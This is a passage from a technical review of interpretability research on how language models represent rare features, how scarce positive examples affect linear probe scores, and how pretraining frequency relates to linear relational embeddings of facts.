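Among the stored features, the frequent ones had higher leverage, which measures the space allotted to a feature and sets the least interference a linear probe can achieve. The rare ones, however, had longer vectors and more negative constants. One would expect this if a network reduces false readings of a rare feature with a more negative constant, then lengthens the feature's vector to make up for the lost output.

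*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tests much steeper differences in frequency. The i-th most frequent feature fires at a rate proportional to 1/i^α, so with α = 1 and 1,000 features, the most frequent feature fires 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The experiments used weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to control how many features the network stored. With ordinary weight decay, the networks kept mainly the most frequent features and dropped the rest, which the paper calls weak superposition. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks every vector at the same relative rate, while the gradient that lengthens a vector is proportional to how often its feature fires.

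Liu and colleagues obtained strong superposition by replacing weight decay with a term that pushes each vector's length towards 1. The networks then stored nearly all the features, although not equally well. The frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1 that were nearly perpendicular to one another. In a network with m dimensions, about m²/2 features could belong to this group, or roughly 200 when m is 20. The rarer features had vectors slightly shorter than 1 and overlapped more.

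| Experiment with unequal firing rates | What happens to the rarest features | Length of their vectors | Overlap with other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, narrow network | Dropped | Near zero | None |
| Guo and colleagues, wide network | Kept | Longer than for frequent features | Higher |
| Liu and colleagues, weak superposition | Dropped | Near zero | None |
| Liu and colleagues, strong superposition | Kept | Shorter than for frequent features | Higher |

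Premise 2 holds for overlap in both sets of experiments, but their results for length differ. The difference may come from the pressure towards length 1 or from the much steeper power law. Neither study trained a separate probe, so it's unclear how much accuracy the rare features lost. In the wide networks of Guo and colleagues, the longer vectors would offset some of the extra interference. A modest difference in overlap might also barely change a probe's accuracy. In the earlier example with 100 active features, halving a feature's leverage lowered accuracy only from 99.9% to 98.8%.

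If training drops a feature completely, no probe can detect it better than chance unless it tends to occur with other features that the network has stored.

### Whether language models drop rare features

Liu and colleagues looked for the same regimes in four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix, called the language model head, which has one vector per token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/m, as it would be for random directions, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

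The way loss falls with model width m also suggests that the models represent rare tokens. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. With that distribution, the toy model predicts that loss would fall very slowly with width if the models represented only frequent tokens. Instead, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell approximately as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that strong superposition predicts. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements don't identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. The vectors in the final matrix may also be a poor guide to features in the middle layers, where researchers usually train probes.

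The formula for the critical width gives only a rough estimate for a middle layer. With 300 active features out of a million, the critical width is about 2,400 dimensions times a constant that nobody has measured for a language model, and unequal firing rates would raise it. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, so the estimate doesn't settle whether they drop their rarest features. Guo and colleagues cite some evidence that models drop features. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, small models trained to imitate a larger one stopped improving at a certain loss if they were too narrow.

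The training objective also affects which features a network represents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply the same nonlinear function to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. When the error was instead raised to powers from 2.5 to 8, the network spread it almost evenly over all 100, because a higher power penalises large errors on a few features more heavily. Language models instead train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct next token. Liu and colleagues suggest that this favours non-zero vectors even for unimportant tokens, since a vector that overlaps negatively with the others keeps such a token's probability low when it would be wrong.

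Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for more than 100 features in seven real language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They restricted each probe to a few neurons to see how widely the model spread a feature. In the early layers, compound words such as "social security" shared neurons with many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, broader features such as "this is Python code" seemed to have their own neurons. This would fit premise 2, because any one compound word is probably much rarer than Python code. But the two kinds of feature also differ in complexity and in where the model computes them. Also, a probe that can use every neuron may detect a feature that shares neurons just as well as one that has its own.

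### Rare features that may still be easy to read

A rarely active feature can still get a strong direction if it is important enough. In the compression network, a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs and has an importance of 100 offers the same gain as one that fires on 10% and has an importance of 1. Arabic script may be like this in a language model. It is rare in mostly English text, but a model that failed to recognise it would predict the next token very badly wherever it appeared.

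However, importance doesn't make a crowded direction acceptable. In the loss given above, Iᵢ multiplies both the error that the network avoids by storing feature i and the error that feature i receives while inactive, so raising Iᵢ leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But it also makes feature i more important relative to the other features, so the network does better to move their directions away from feature i's. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the rest always gets a full dimension, whatever the kurtosis.

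A rare feature can also share its direction with other features without reducing a probe's accuracy, if they are never active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on two pairs of features. The features in each pair were never active together, and the networks gave them opposite directions. Each feature had only half a dimension, but the two could not interfere with each other, so a linear probe could detect either one without error. Ivanov and colleagues give marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of two subjects that a language model could store in the same dimensions because they hardly ever appear in the same text.

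In an extreme case, 100 features could share a plane if only one were ever active at a time. Spaced evenly around a circle, each would have a capacity of 0.02. A probe along one feature's vector would output 1 for that feature and at most 0.998 for any other, so a threshold between these values would classify every input correctly. Even slight noise would cause errors, whereas with an opposite pair, the probe's outputs for a feature's presence and absence are a full unit apart.

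The hardest case for premise 2 is a feature that training never rewarded the network for storing. Its importance is zero, so the compression network would give it no capacity. Yet a linear readout can recover some such features even from networks with random weights. Shi and colleagues review a proof of this by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for the AND of two features, which is present when both features are. In a suitable random network with one layer of neurons, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs, provided that few inputs are active at once. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of neurons.

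With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 such pairs, and if each feature fires independently on 1% of inputs, each AND is true on only 0.01% of inputs. The random network has no direction set aside for any of them. They can still be read because a neuron that receives both features responds differently when the two are active together, and averaging over many such neurons reduces the interference from other inputs. The proof builds the readout from the network's known weights, but a probe would have to learn it from labelled examples. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about one positive example for each pair.

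## How few positive examples affect a probe and its score

Premise 4 of the argument for a frequency effect was that a probe's accuracy follows the ratio of signal to interference. This is true of the best possible probe, tested on a fixed mix of examples. In practice, experimenters fit a probe on one limited sample and score it on another. Too few positive examples in either sample can lower a rare feature's score, even if the feature's direction is clear.

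### Fitting a probe on few positives

The simplest fitted probe is the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, as it is with random feature directions, the difference between the true averages points along the target's representation vector. With only a few positives, their measured average is inexact. Averaging n₊ positives divides the noise variance in each coordinate by n₊, but the errors add up over all d coordinates. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the squared length of the error is about d/n₊ for the average of the positives and d/n₋ for the average of n₋ negatives.

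In the same units, the true difference between the averages has length Δ, the signal-to-interference ratio of the best probe. The errors are nearly perpendicular to this difference, so they add almost no signal, but they lengthen the probe vector and let in more noise. The ratio falls from Δ to

Δ² / √(Δ² + d/n₊ + d/n₋)

*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) proves the corresponding error rates in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples grow together. As before, balanced accuracy with the best threshold is Φ(half the ratio).

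In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, Δ is 6.4. Suppose an experimenter labels 10,000 random inputs for four features that have equally good directions but different firing rates. With unlimited data, the probe for each feature would have a balanced accuracy of 99.93%.

| Firing rate | Positives in the sample | Balanced accuracy with the best threshold | Positives missed with the usual threshold |
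|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 98.8% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83.3% | nearly all |
| 0.01% | 1 | 62.5% | nearly all |

The usual threshold lies halfway between the probe's average outputs for the positive and negative training examples. Noise in the positive training examples helped to set the probe's direction, so it also raises their outputs. New positives don't share that noise, so they score lower. With 100 positive training examples, the threshold is almost exactly at the average output for new positives, and the probe misses about half of them. With 10, the probe still has an AUC of 0.91, but it detects almost no positives at this threshold. Wang and Jiang derive a correction to the threshold that removes this bias.

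The error in the positive average is as large as the signal when n₊ equals d/Δ². For random directions, this equals k, the number of other active features, which is 100 here. A wider layer doesn't require more positives in this model, because the extra dimensions reduce interference as fast as they add coordinates to estimate. However, halving the length of the target's vector quadruples the number of positives needed.

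To correct for the noise covariance, an experimenter must also estimate the covariance matrix, which has over 8 million separate entries for 4,096 dimensions. Wang and Jiang show that estimating it from n examples in d dimensions multiplies the ratio by a further √(1 − d/n). With 8,192 examples, this alone would lower the ratio from 6.4 to 4.5 and balanced accuracy from 99.93% to 98.8%. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the standard formula for the probe cannot be used.

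A shortage of positives affects the estimate of the covariance less than the estimate of the positive-class mean. If the noise is the same in both classes, negatives are as useful as positives for estimating its covariance, and a rare feature has plenty of negatives.

### Regularisation, class weights and balanced samples

Regularisation penalises large weights. In linear discriminant analysis, the usual form adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the estimated covariance matrix, which makes it invertible. With a small λ, the probe can still avoid noisy directions, including those that look noisy only by chance. With a very large λ, its direction approaches the difference between the class averages. The best value depends on the noise. Wang and Jiang point out that if the noise is equally strong in every direction, ignoring the covariance always beats estimating it. But if a few common features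 cause most of the interference, a probe that ignores the covariance can't avoid them. Neither choice makes up for having too few positives to estimate their average accurately.

Logistic regression has a related problem. In thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate a small training set perfectly, so training accuracy is 100% however good or bad the probe is. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, which unpenalised logistic regression approaches on such data. They find that fitting moves training examples that would otherwise fall on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, to the edge of the margin, but does not do the same for new examples. This affects a larger share of the smaller class, so that class's accuracy drops more on new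 data. They observed the pattern in film reviews, using 768 activations from the language model BERT and 6,377 training examples, of which 2% were negative reviews.

For very large d and a very small minority class, Lyu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, which depend on the number of dimensions per positive example, d/n₊:

- If d/n₊ is much smaller than Δ², the probe classifies both classes well.
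- If d/n₊ lies well between Δ² and Δ⁴, the probe misses nearly all positives unless the experimenter moves the threshold, after which it classifies both classes well.
- If d/n₊ is much larger than Δ⁴, no threshold does better than guessing.

In the 4,096-dimensional example, the two boundaries are at about 100 positives and between two and three positives. Both are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than sharp limits, which is why the table shows a gradual decline. *New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* (2021) describes the same extreme, where the error on the smaller class approaches 100% and the error on the larger class approaches zero. It attributes this to the combination of high dimension and unequal class sizes.

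Class weighting makes each positive example count more in the training loss, usually so that the two classes have equal total weight. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a higher weight on a rare positive class favours recall, the share of positives that the probe detects, over precision. Lyu and colleagues study a similar adjustment that gives the smaller class a wider margin. They prove that on separable data this adjustment moves the threshold and leaves the probe's direction unchanged. It can therefore greatly improve accuracy on the positives without changing AUC.

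Experimenters can also balance the classes by discarding negatives, but this makes the estimated average of the negatives less precise too. In the example, cutting the negatives from nearly 10,000 to the number of positives lowers balanced accuracy from 83.3% to 75.8% with 10 positives, and from 98.8% to 96.8% with 100. Repeating the positives instead has the same effect on the loss as giving them more weight.

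In theoretical work, the best sampling method depends on the setting. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, find that leaving the data unchanged works best in a symmetric toy problem, whichever loss or classifier they choose. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, calculate the exact performance of linear classifiers in high dimensions and find that a mixture of discarding negatives and adding positives improves it. The best mixture depends on the imbalance, the data and the performance measure.

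### Experiments with few positives

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising basketball players, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. The probes read the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. The researchers tested the effect of scarce data with 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, and the effect of class imbalance by varying the positive rate in 19 steps.

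One study tested whether probes on the directions of a sparse autoencoder do better than probes on the raw activations when data are scarce or unbalanced. An autoencoder direction might already correspond to the target, which would leave the probe less to learn from the examples. For each task, the researchers used validation scores to choose among five methods for raw activations, including logistic regression. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not meaningfully improve average performance at any sample size or proportion of positive examples.

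Ordinary probes on raw activations thus performed well compared with the alternative when positives were few. However, this comparison between methods doesn't measure how much accuracy each probe loses from having few positives. Choosing a method was also difficult at the smallest dataset sizes, because most methods had perfect validation scores.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) varies the number of positive examples for a fixed feature. The model and the feature's direction stay the same, so any change in the score comes from fitting the probe. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other was to detect dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Both tasks used only examples for which the model itself seemed able to give the right answer, and all test sets had equal numbers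 of positives and negatives.

The experiments compared balanced training sets with sets that kept many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes, not all of which were linear probes on raw activations. Recall is measured at the threshold where 1% of negatives cause a false alarm.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
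|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The formula for estimated averages gives a similar pattern for AUC. In the 4,096-dimensional example, keeping nearly 10,000 negatives instead of only as many as there are positives raises AUC from 0.84 to 0.91 with 10 positives, but only from 0.996 to 0.999 with 100. The gain didn't clearly carry over to a different kind of text. When probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails were tested on text-message spam, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

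Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam emails modeled on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, performance got worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models usually but not always needed fewer positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so a subtler feature may need many more examples.

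### One detector at different positive rates

The positives in the test set affect the score separately. Take a detector that is wrong on 0.07% of positives and 0.07% of negatives, like the best probe in the 4,096-dimensional example. If p is the positive rate of the test set, its precision is

0.9993p / (0.9993p + 0.0007(1 − p))

The table shows how its scores change with p. Gurnee and colleagues' main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

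| Positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.93% | 50% | 99.93% | 0.999 |
| 10% | 99.93% | 90% | 99.4% | 0.997 |
| 1% | 99.93% | 99% | 93.5% | 0.966 |
| 0.1% | 99.93% | 99.9% | 58.8% | 0.741 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.93% | 99.999% | 1.4% | 0.028 |

Every row uses the same detector, and its AUC is always over 0.9999. At the lowest positive rate, it is less accurate than a rule that always answers "no", whose AUC is 0.5. Precision falls because the number of negatives per positive rises. Among 10 million inputs with 100 positives, the detector finds nearly all 100 but also wrongly flags about 7,000 negatives.

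Precision at a feature's natural frequency matters to anyone who has to check the probe's alarms, but it is a misleading measure of how well a network represents the feature. On random text, a probe for a rare feature will have lower precision and F1 than a probe for a common one, even if both have the same false positive and false negative rates.

AUC doesn't depend on the positive rate, but estimates of it are unreliable when the test set has few positives. If the true AUC is 0.95 and the outputs follow bell curves, an estimate from 10 positives and many negatives has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.003 for 1,000 positives. AUC also barely differs among very good probes. Detectors with error rates of 0.07% and 0.007% both have AUCs above 0.9999, but at a positive rate of 1 in 100,000 the first has a precision of 1.4% and the second 12.5%. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate,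 which Tyagi and Heimersheim report alongside AUC, doesn't depend on the positive rate either, and it can show such differences if the chosen rate is low enough. But measuring very low false-alarm rates takes many negatives. With 2,000 negatives, the expected number of false alarms is 1.4 for the first detector and 0.14 for the second.

### A fair comparison of rare and frequent features

To test whether a network represents rare features less clearly, an experimenter would have to give every probe the same number of positives and the same positive rate, in both training and testing, and use a measure such as AUC. The features would also have to be equally well labelled and equally difficult to recognise, which sampling can't ensure.

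The same rate of labelling mistakes lowers a probe's score more when the feature is rare. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 0.1% of negatives as positive and make no other mistakes. For a feature present in 10% of inputs, about 0.9% of the labelled positives are then wrong. For one present in 0.13%, the measured rate of Arabic script, about 43% are wrong. Even a perfect probe would then have a measured AUC of only 0.78 for the rare feature, compared with 0.996 for the common one. Balancing the sample doesn't help, because the experimenter still draws from the same mislabelled positives. Mistakes are common even in established data sets. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard collection labelled for grammaticality, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels.

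The difficulty of a probing task depends on the negative examples as well as on the feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random words, the probe can succeed by detecting any person's name. If all the examples are names, it may instead detect anything political. Accidental clues can also make a task easier. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human-written ones, and that a probe trained to tell the two apart responded mainly to punctuation.

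Comparing probes at several training set sizes would reveal more than comparing them at one large size. In the 4,096-dimensional example with only 25 other active features, halving the length of the target's vector barely lowers the accuracy of a probe fitted on unlimited data. But with 10 positives and many negatives, balanced accuracy is 83.3% for the half-length vector and 99.97% for the full-length one. Scores may therefore show that one feature's direction is weaker only when positives are scarce, provided they are equally scarce for both features. Scores at such small sizes depend heavily on which examples are drawn, so each should be averaged over many draws.

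The distillation experiment described at the beginning uses balanced samples of equal size, so it meets the conditions on sample size and positive rate. But some of the categories, such as French, computer code and legal text, may be easier to recognise than others at any frequency. A stricter test would train two copies of a network on texts that differ only in how often one feature appears, then fit probes for that feature on the same labelled examples in both. Because the labels and the difficulty of the examples would be identical, a consistent gap between the probes' scores would have to come from the networks.

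## Pretraining frequency and the linear decoding of factual relations

Premise 5 of the argument for a frequency effect was that corpus frequency affects facts the way firing rate affects features. Training two copies of a language model on data that differ only in frequency is very expensive, so Merullo and colleagues compared frequent and rare relations within existing models. They found that a linear approximation of the model works much better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together. A later study found a weaker link to frequency and a stronger link to how readily the model associates the answer with the subject.

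### How a linear relational embedding works

Both studies use a method introduced in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. When a language model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its earlier layers collect information about him in s, the activations at the last token of his name. Later layers use s to compute o, the final activations at the word "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet".

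The computation from s to o passes through many nonlinear steps. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces all of them with a matrix W, a vector b and a scaling factor β:

o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix comes from the model's derivatives. At any given subject, the Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in o changes when a number in s increases slightly. To build an LRE for "plays the instrument", Hernandez and colleagues proceed as follows:

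1. They choose eight musicians and prompt the model with each in turn, placing the other seven musicians and their instruments first so that the model knows what kind of answer to give.
2. They compute the Jacobian Jᵢ for each musician and average the eight tables to get W.
3. They subtract Jᵢsᵢ from each musician's output oᵢ and average the eight results to get b.
4. They multiply W by β.

If β is 1, the LRE's estimate for a new musician is the average of oᵢ + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the eight known ones. Each term takes a known musician's output and uses the slope Jᵢ to adjust it for the difference between the two subjects. If s and o were single numbers, and a known musician had s = 2, o = 5 and a slope of 0.4, that musician's term for a new musician with s = 3 would be 5 + 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 5.4.

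Transformers repeatedly normalise their activations, and the slope at one subject systematically underestimates how much the output changes between two subjects. The scaling factor β corrects for this. For four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W implied. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the LREs reproduced 43% of the model's answers when β was 1 and 59% when it was raised to 2.25.

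### Faithfulness and causality

An LRE's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which its top-ranked token matches the model's, whether or not the model's answer is true. If a model wrongly output "trombone" as Miles Davis's instrument, a faithful LRE would also output "trombone".

Causality tests the LRE by running it backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one takes the output o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and calculates the change in s that should produce it:

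Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that ignores the directions with the least effect on the output, because inverting those would mostly amplify noise. One then adds Δs to the activations for "Miles Davis" and runs the rest of the model. Causality is the share of these edits that change the answer as intended.

The table shows both scores for some of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested on GPT-J.

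| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person and instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| City and country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person and father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company and chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

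These scores cover only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, so wrong answers from the model can't explain the low scores. GPT-J correctly names many chief executives, but the LRE almost never reproduces those answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that when a relation has hundreds of possible answers, a model may be unable to encode them all linearly at a single layer.

Causality scores are nearly always higher than faithfulness scores, because even a rough approximation can push the activations far enough in the right direction. They correlate at 0.84 across relations but differ widely for some, such as city and country. Two studies that use different scores can therefore reach different conclusions about the same relation.

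### Why a poor LRE doesn't imply a poor probe

An LRE needs far fewer examples than a trained probe because it takes its weights from the model's derivatives. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, W has almost 17 million entries. Regression can't determine that many weights from eight examples, but a single Jacobian supplies all of them. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the same number of examples, it reproduced the model's answers less often than the LRE did.

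With thousands of examples, a trained probe can do much better than an LRE. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the language, tense, truth and subjectivity of sentences. For each question, they trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from its activations on the sentence alone. The probes used about 6,500 to 8,000 training sentences per question, while the LREs used five. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes matched the model's most likely answers with F1 scores of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense and 0.94 for truth, and the LRE came close only for truth.

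The two methods needed different prompts, and the LRE's prompt sometimes biased the model towards one answer, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. The four questions also concern properties of sentences rather than facts about people and places, and Valer and colleagues did not measure corpus frequency. But Ravfogel and colleagues used linear maps to recover many attributes of people, companies and films from the activations for their names, and they also attribute their success partly to having more training data for each relation than an LRE uses.

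A low LRE score for a rare relation doesn't show that a probe would also fail. The model may retrieve the answer through a nonlinear computation that the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture, but still represent that answer in a form a linear probe can read.

### Co-occurrence and causality in three models

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J for 25 factual relations, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They excluded the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The OLMo models' training data and intermediate versions are public, so the researchers could count co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. GPT-J's exact training batches were not available, so they counted documents in the Pile instead.

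The study relied mainly on causality rather than faithfulness because, early in training, a model may give the same answer to almost every question. An LRE that always gives that answer is then highly faithful even though it has captured nothing about the relation.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Merullo and colleagues regard a relation with causality above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. They report that relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and objects co-occurred on average about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, though some relations reached it with fewer. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

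The thresholds applied throughout training. At an early checkpoint, relations whose average count was already above the threshold were very likely to have good LREs. This makes it less likely that the correlation arises only because counts and LRE quality both increase during training.

It also shows that corpus frequency and firing rate differ. A pair that co-occurs 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens makes up nearly 50 times as large a share of the data as one that co-occurs 1,000 times in 2 trillion. If the same threshold holds in both cases, linearity depends on the total number of exposures, not their share of the data. In the toy compression networks, the best arrangement of features depended on their firing rates, which are shares. This is evidence against treating the two quantities as interchangeable, as Premise 5 does.

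The correlation was much weaker for eight commonsense relations, at 0.42 in OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues point out that co-occurrence may be a poor proxy in these cases. A text can explain what a historian does without containing the phrase "researching history", which is the subject paired with "historian" in the data.

### The case of stars and constellations

Causality also correlated with the model's five-shot accuracy, at 0.74 in OLMo-7B. By the end of training, causality and accuracy differed by at most 11 percentage points on average. So for most relations, a model that answers well also has a good LRE.

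The main exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly, but the causality score was only 44%, and each star co-occurred with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model seems to produce these answers without a linear map from subject to object, which is consistent with a linear representation taking more exposures to form than correct answers do.

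Another possible explanation for the high accuracy and low co-occurrence is the way the data set names stars. It contains names such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model can work out the constellation from the name without having stored a fact about that star. Counts based on exact names also miss any text that calls the star something else.

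### Predicting corpus frequency from LRE scores

If frequency shapes linear structure, we should be able to estimate how often a term appeared in a language model's training data by examining the model. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to make this estimate and tested it on relations left out of its training. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer, while the other also used faithfulness and causality.

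They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true frequency. Within OLMo-7B, the version with LRE scores estimated object frequency correctly about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than the version without them. They then fitted the method on one model and tested it on another. The last column gives the results of always guessing the average frequency.

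| Quantity | Fitted on | Tested on | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object frequency | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object frequency | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The percentages are higher for co-occurrence, but the improvement over guessing the average is smaller, and in one direction it is only one percentage point. Co-occurrence counts cluster around their average, so that guess often falls within the permitted range. The LRE scores therefore contain some information about how common an object is, but little about how often it appears with a particular subject. This is surprising because co-occurrence correlated most strongly with causality across relations.

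Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" in GPT-J's data was 27,094, but the method estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. For the constellation Boötes, it estimated 974,550 instead of 2,817.

### A readout without the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, ask whether the linearity of a relation depends on the relation at all. They start by splitting the LRE into two parts. The first is the average output for the reference subjects, which they call the anchor. The second depends on how the new subject differs from them. The estimate is the average over the reference subjects of

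oᵢ + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Their readout, the entity lens, uses only the second part, and its prompt doesn't specify the relation. For Miles Davis, they use the prompt "Miles Davis is known for" and calculate the Jacobians for other people in the same prompt. They average Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over these people and convert the result into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary. If the model outputs "trumpet" when prompted for his instrument, they look up the rank of "trumpet". A relation scores well if the model's outputs for it usually rank near the top.

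They tested the lens on OLMo 3 7B with 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The median rank of the model's answer was about 7 for capitals, 50 for instruments, 5,000 for fathers and 30,000 for chief executives. The lens score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LREs. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 when they left out one type of subject at a time, such as all relations about people.

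Rohweder and colleagues hypothesize that salience explains the correlation. A relation would be linearly decodable to the extent that its answer is already prominent among the model's associations with the subject, before any question specifies the relation. For example, Paris is prominent among the associations with France, while a musician's father is rarely prominent among those with the musician.

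To check salience without the lens, they had the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often the correct object appeared. It appeared 96% of the time for the country of a city, 29% for the capital of a country and 11% for a person's father. Across 14 relations, this frequency had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens placed the object in its top five.

The lens and the LRE both rely on averaged Jacobians, so they might succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to salience. The free-writing measure doesn't use Jacobians, so its correlation with LRE faithfulness supports the salience hypothesis more directly. The rank correlation is about 0.70, calculated from the published scores for the same 14 relations. However, 14 relations is a small sample, and the model wrote about capitals fairly rarely, even though their LRE was among the most faithful.

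Rohweder and colleagues also exchanged parts between LREs, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. The LRE for capitals got 12 right, and it still got 12 right when they replaced its subject-dependent part with the one from the LRE for largest cities. The anchor alone got none. The anchor therefore seems to determine which relation the LRE decodes, while the subject-dependent part supplies information about the country that works for either relation. The number fell to 7 when they replaced the subject-dependent part with the relation-free lens, so the prompt about the relation still helped.

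### Results on other models

The lens predicted faithfulness less well on the six other models. The table also shows results for the logit lens, an older, simpler readout that applies the model's final decoding step directly to the subject's activations.

| Model | Correlation of entity lens with faithfulness | Correlation of logit lens with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
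| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

All seven correlations for the entity lens are positive, which suggests that the link isn't specific to OLMo. On Qwen3 8B the logit lens did better, even though it uses neither a Jacobian nor the relation. This is also evidence against the idea that shared Jacobians explain the whole correlation.

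The results depend on details of the prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.34 with the original wording. It rose to 0.66 when Rohweder and colleagues added a line break at the beginning, which they did because activations at the first position of a text were unusually large. Other neutral prompts gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73.

The results also depend on the reference subjects. If the lens compares a French speaker with eight other French speakers, the subtraction removes what they share, including their language. The median rank of "French" then worsens from 47 to 665. A version that averages Jᵢs without subtracting the reference subjects avoids this problem and did about as well overall, with a correlation of 0.77 on OLMo 3 7B.

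### Few possible answers, shared first tokens and ambiguous names

Some relations have high LRE scores even though their answers aren't salient, because there are few answers to choose from. The LRE for the gender of names has only two options, and the LRE for the continents of landmarks has five. The landmark LRE reproduced 92% of the model's answers, although the entity lens gave those answers a median rank of about 270. In contrast, LREs for fathers, mothers and chief executives were even less faithful than their low lens scores predicted. Each of these relations has hundreds of possible answers, nearly all of them different.

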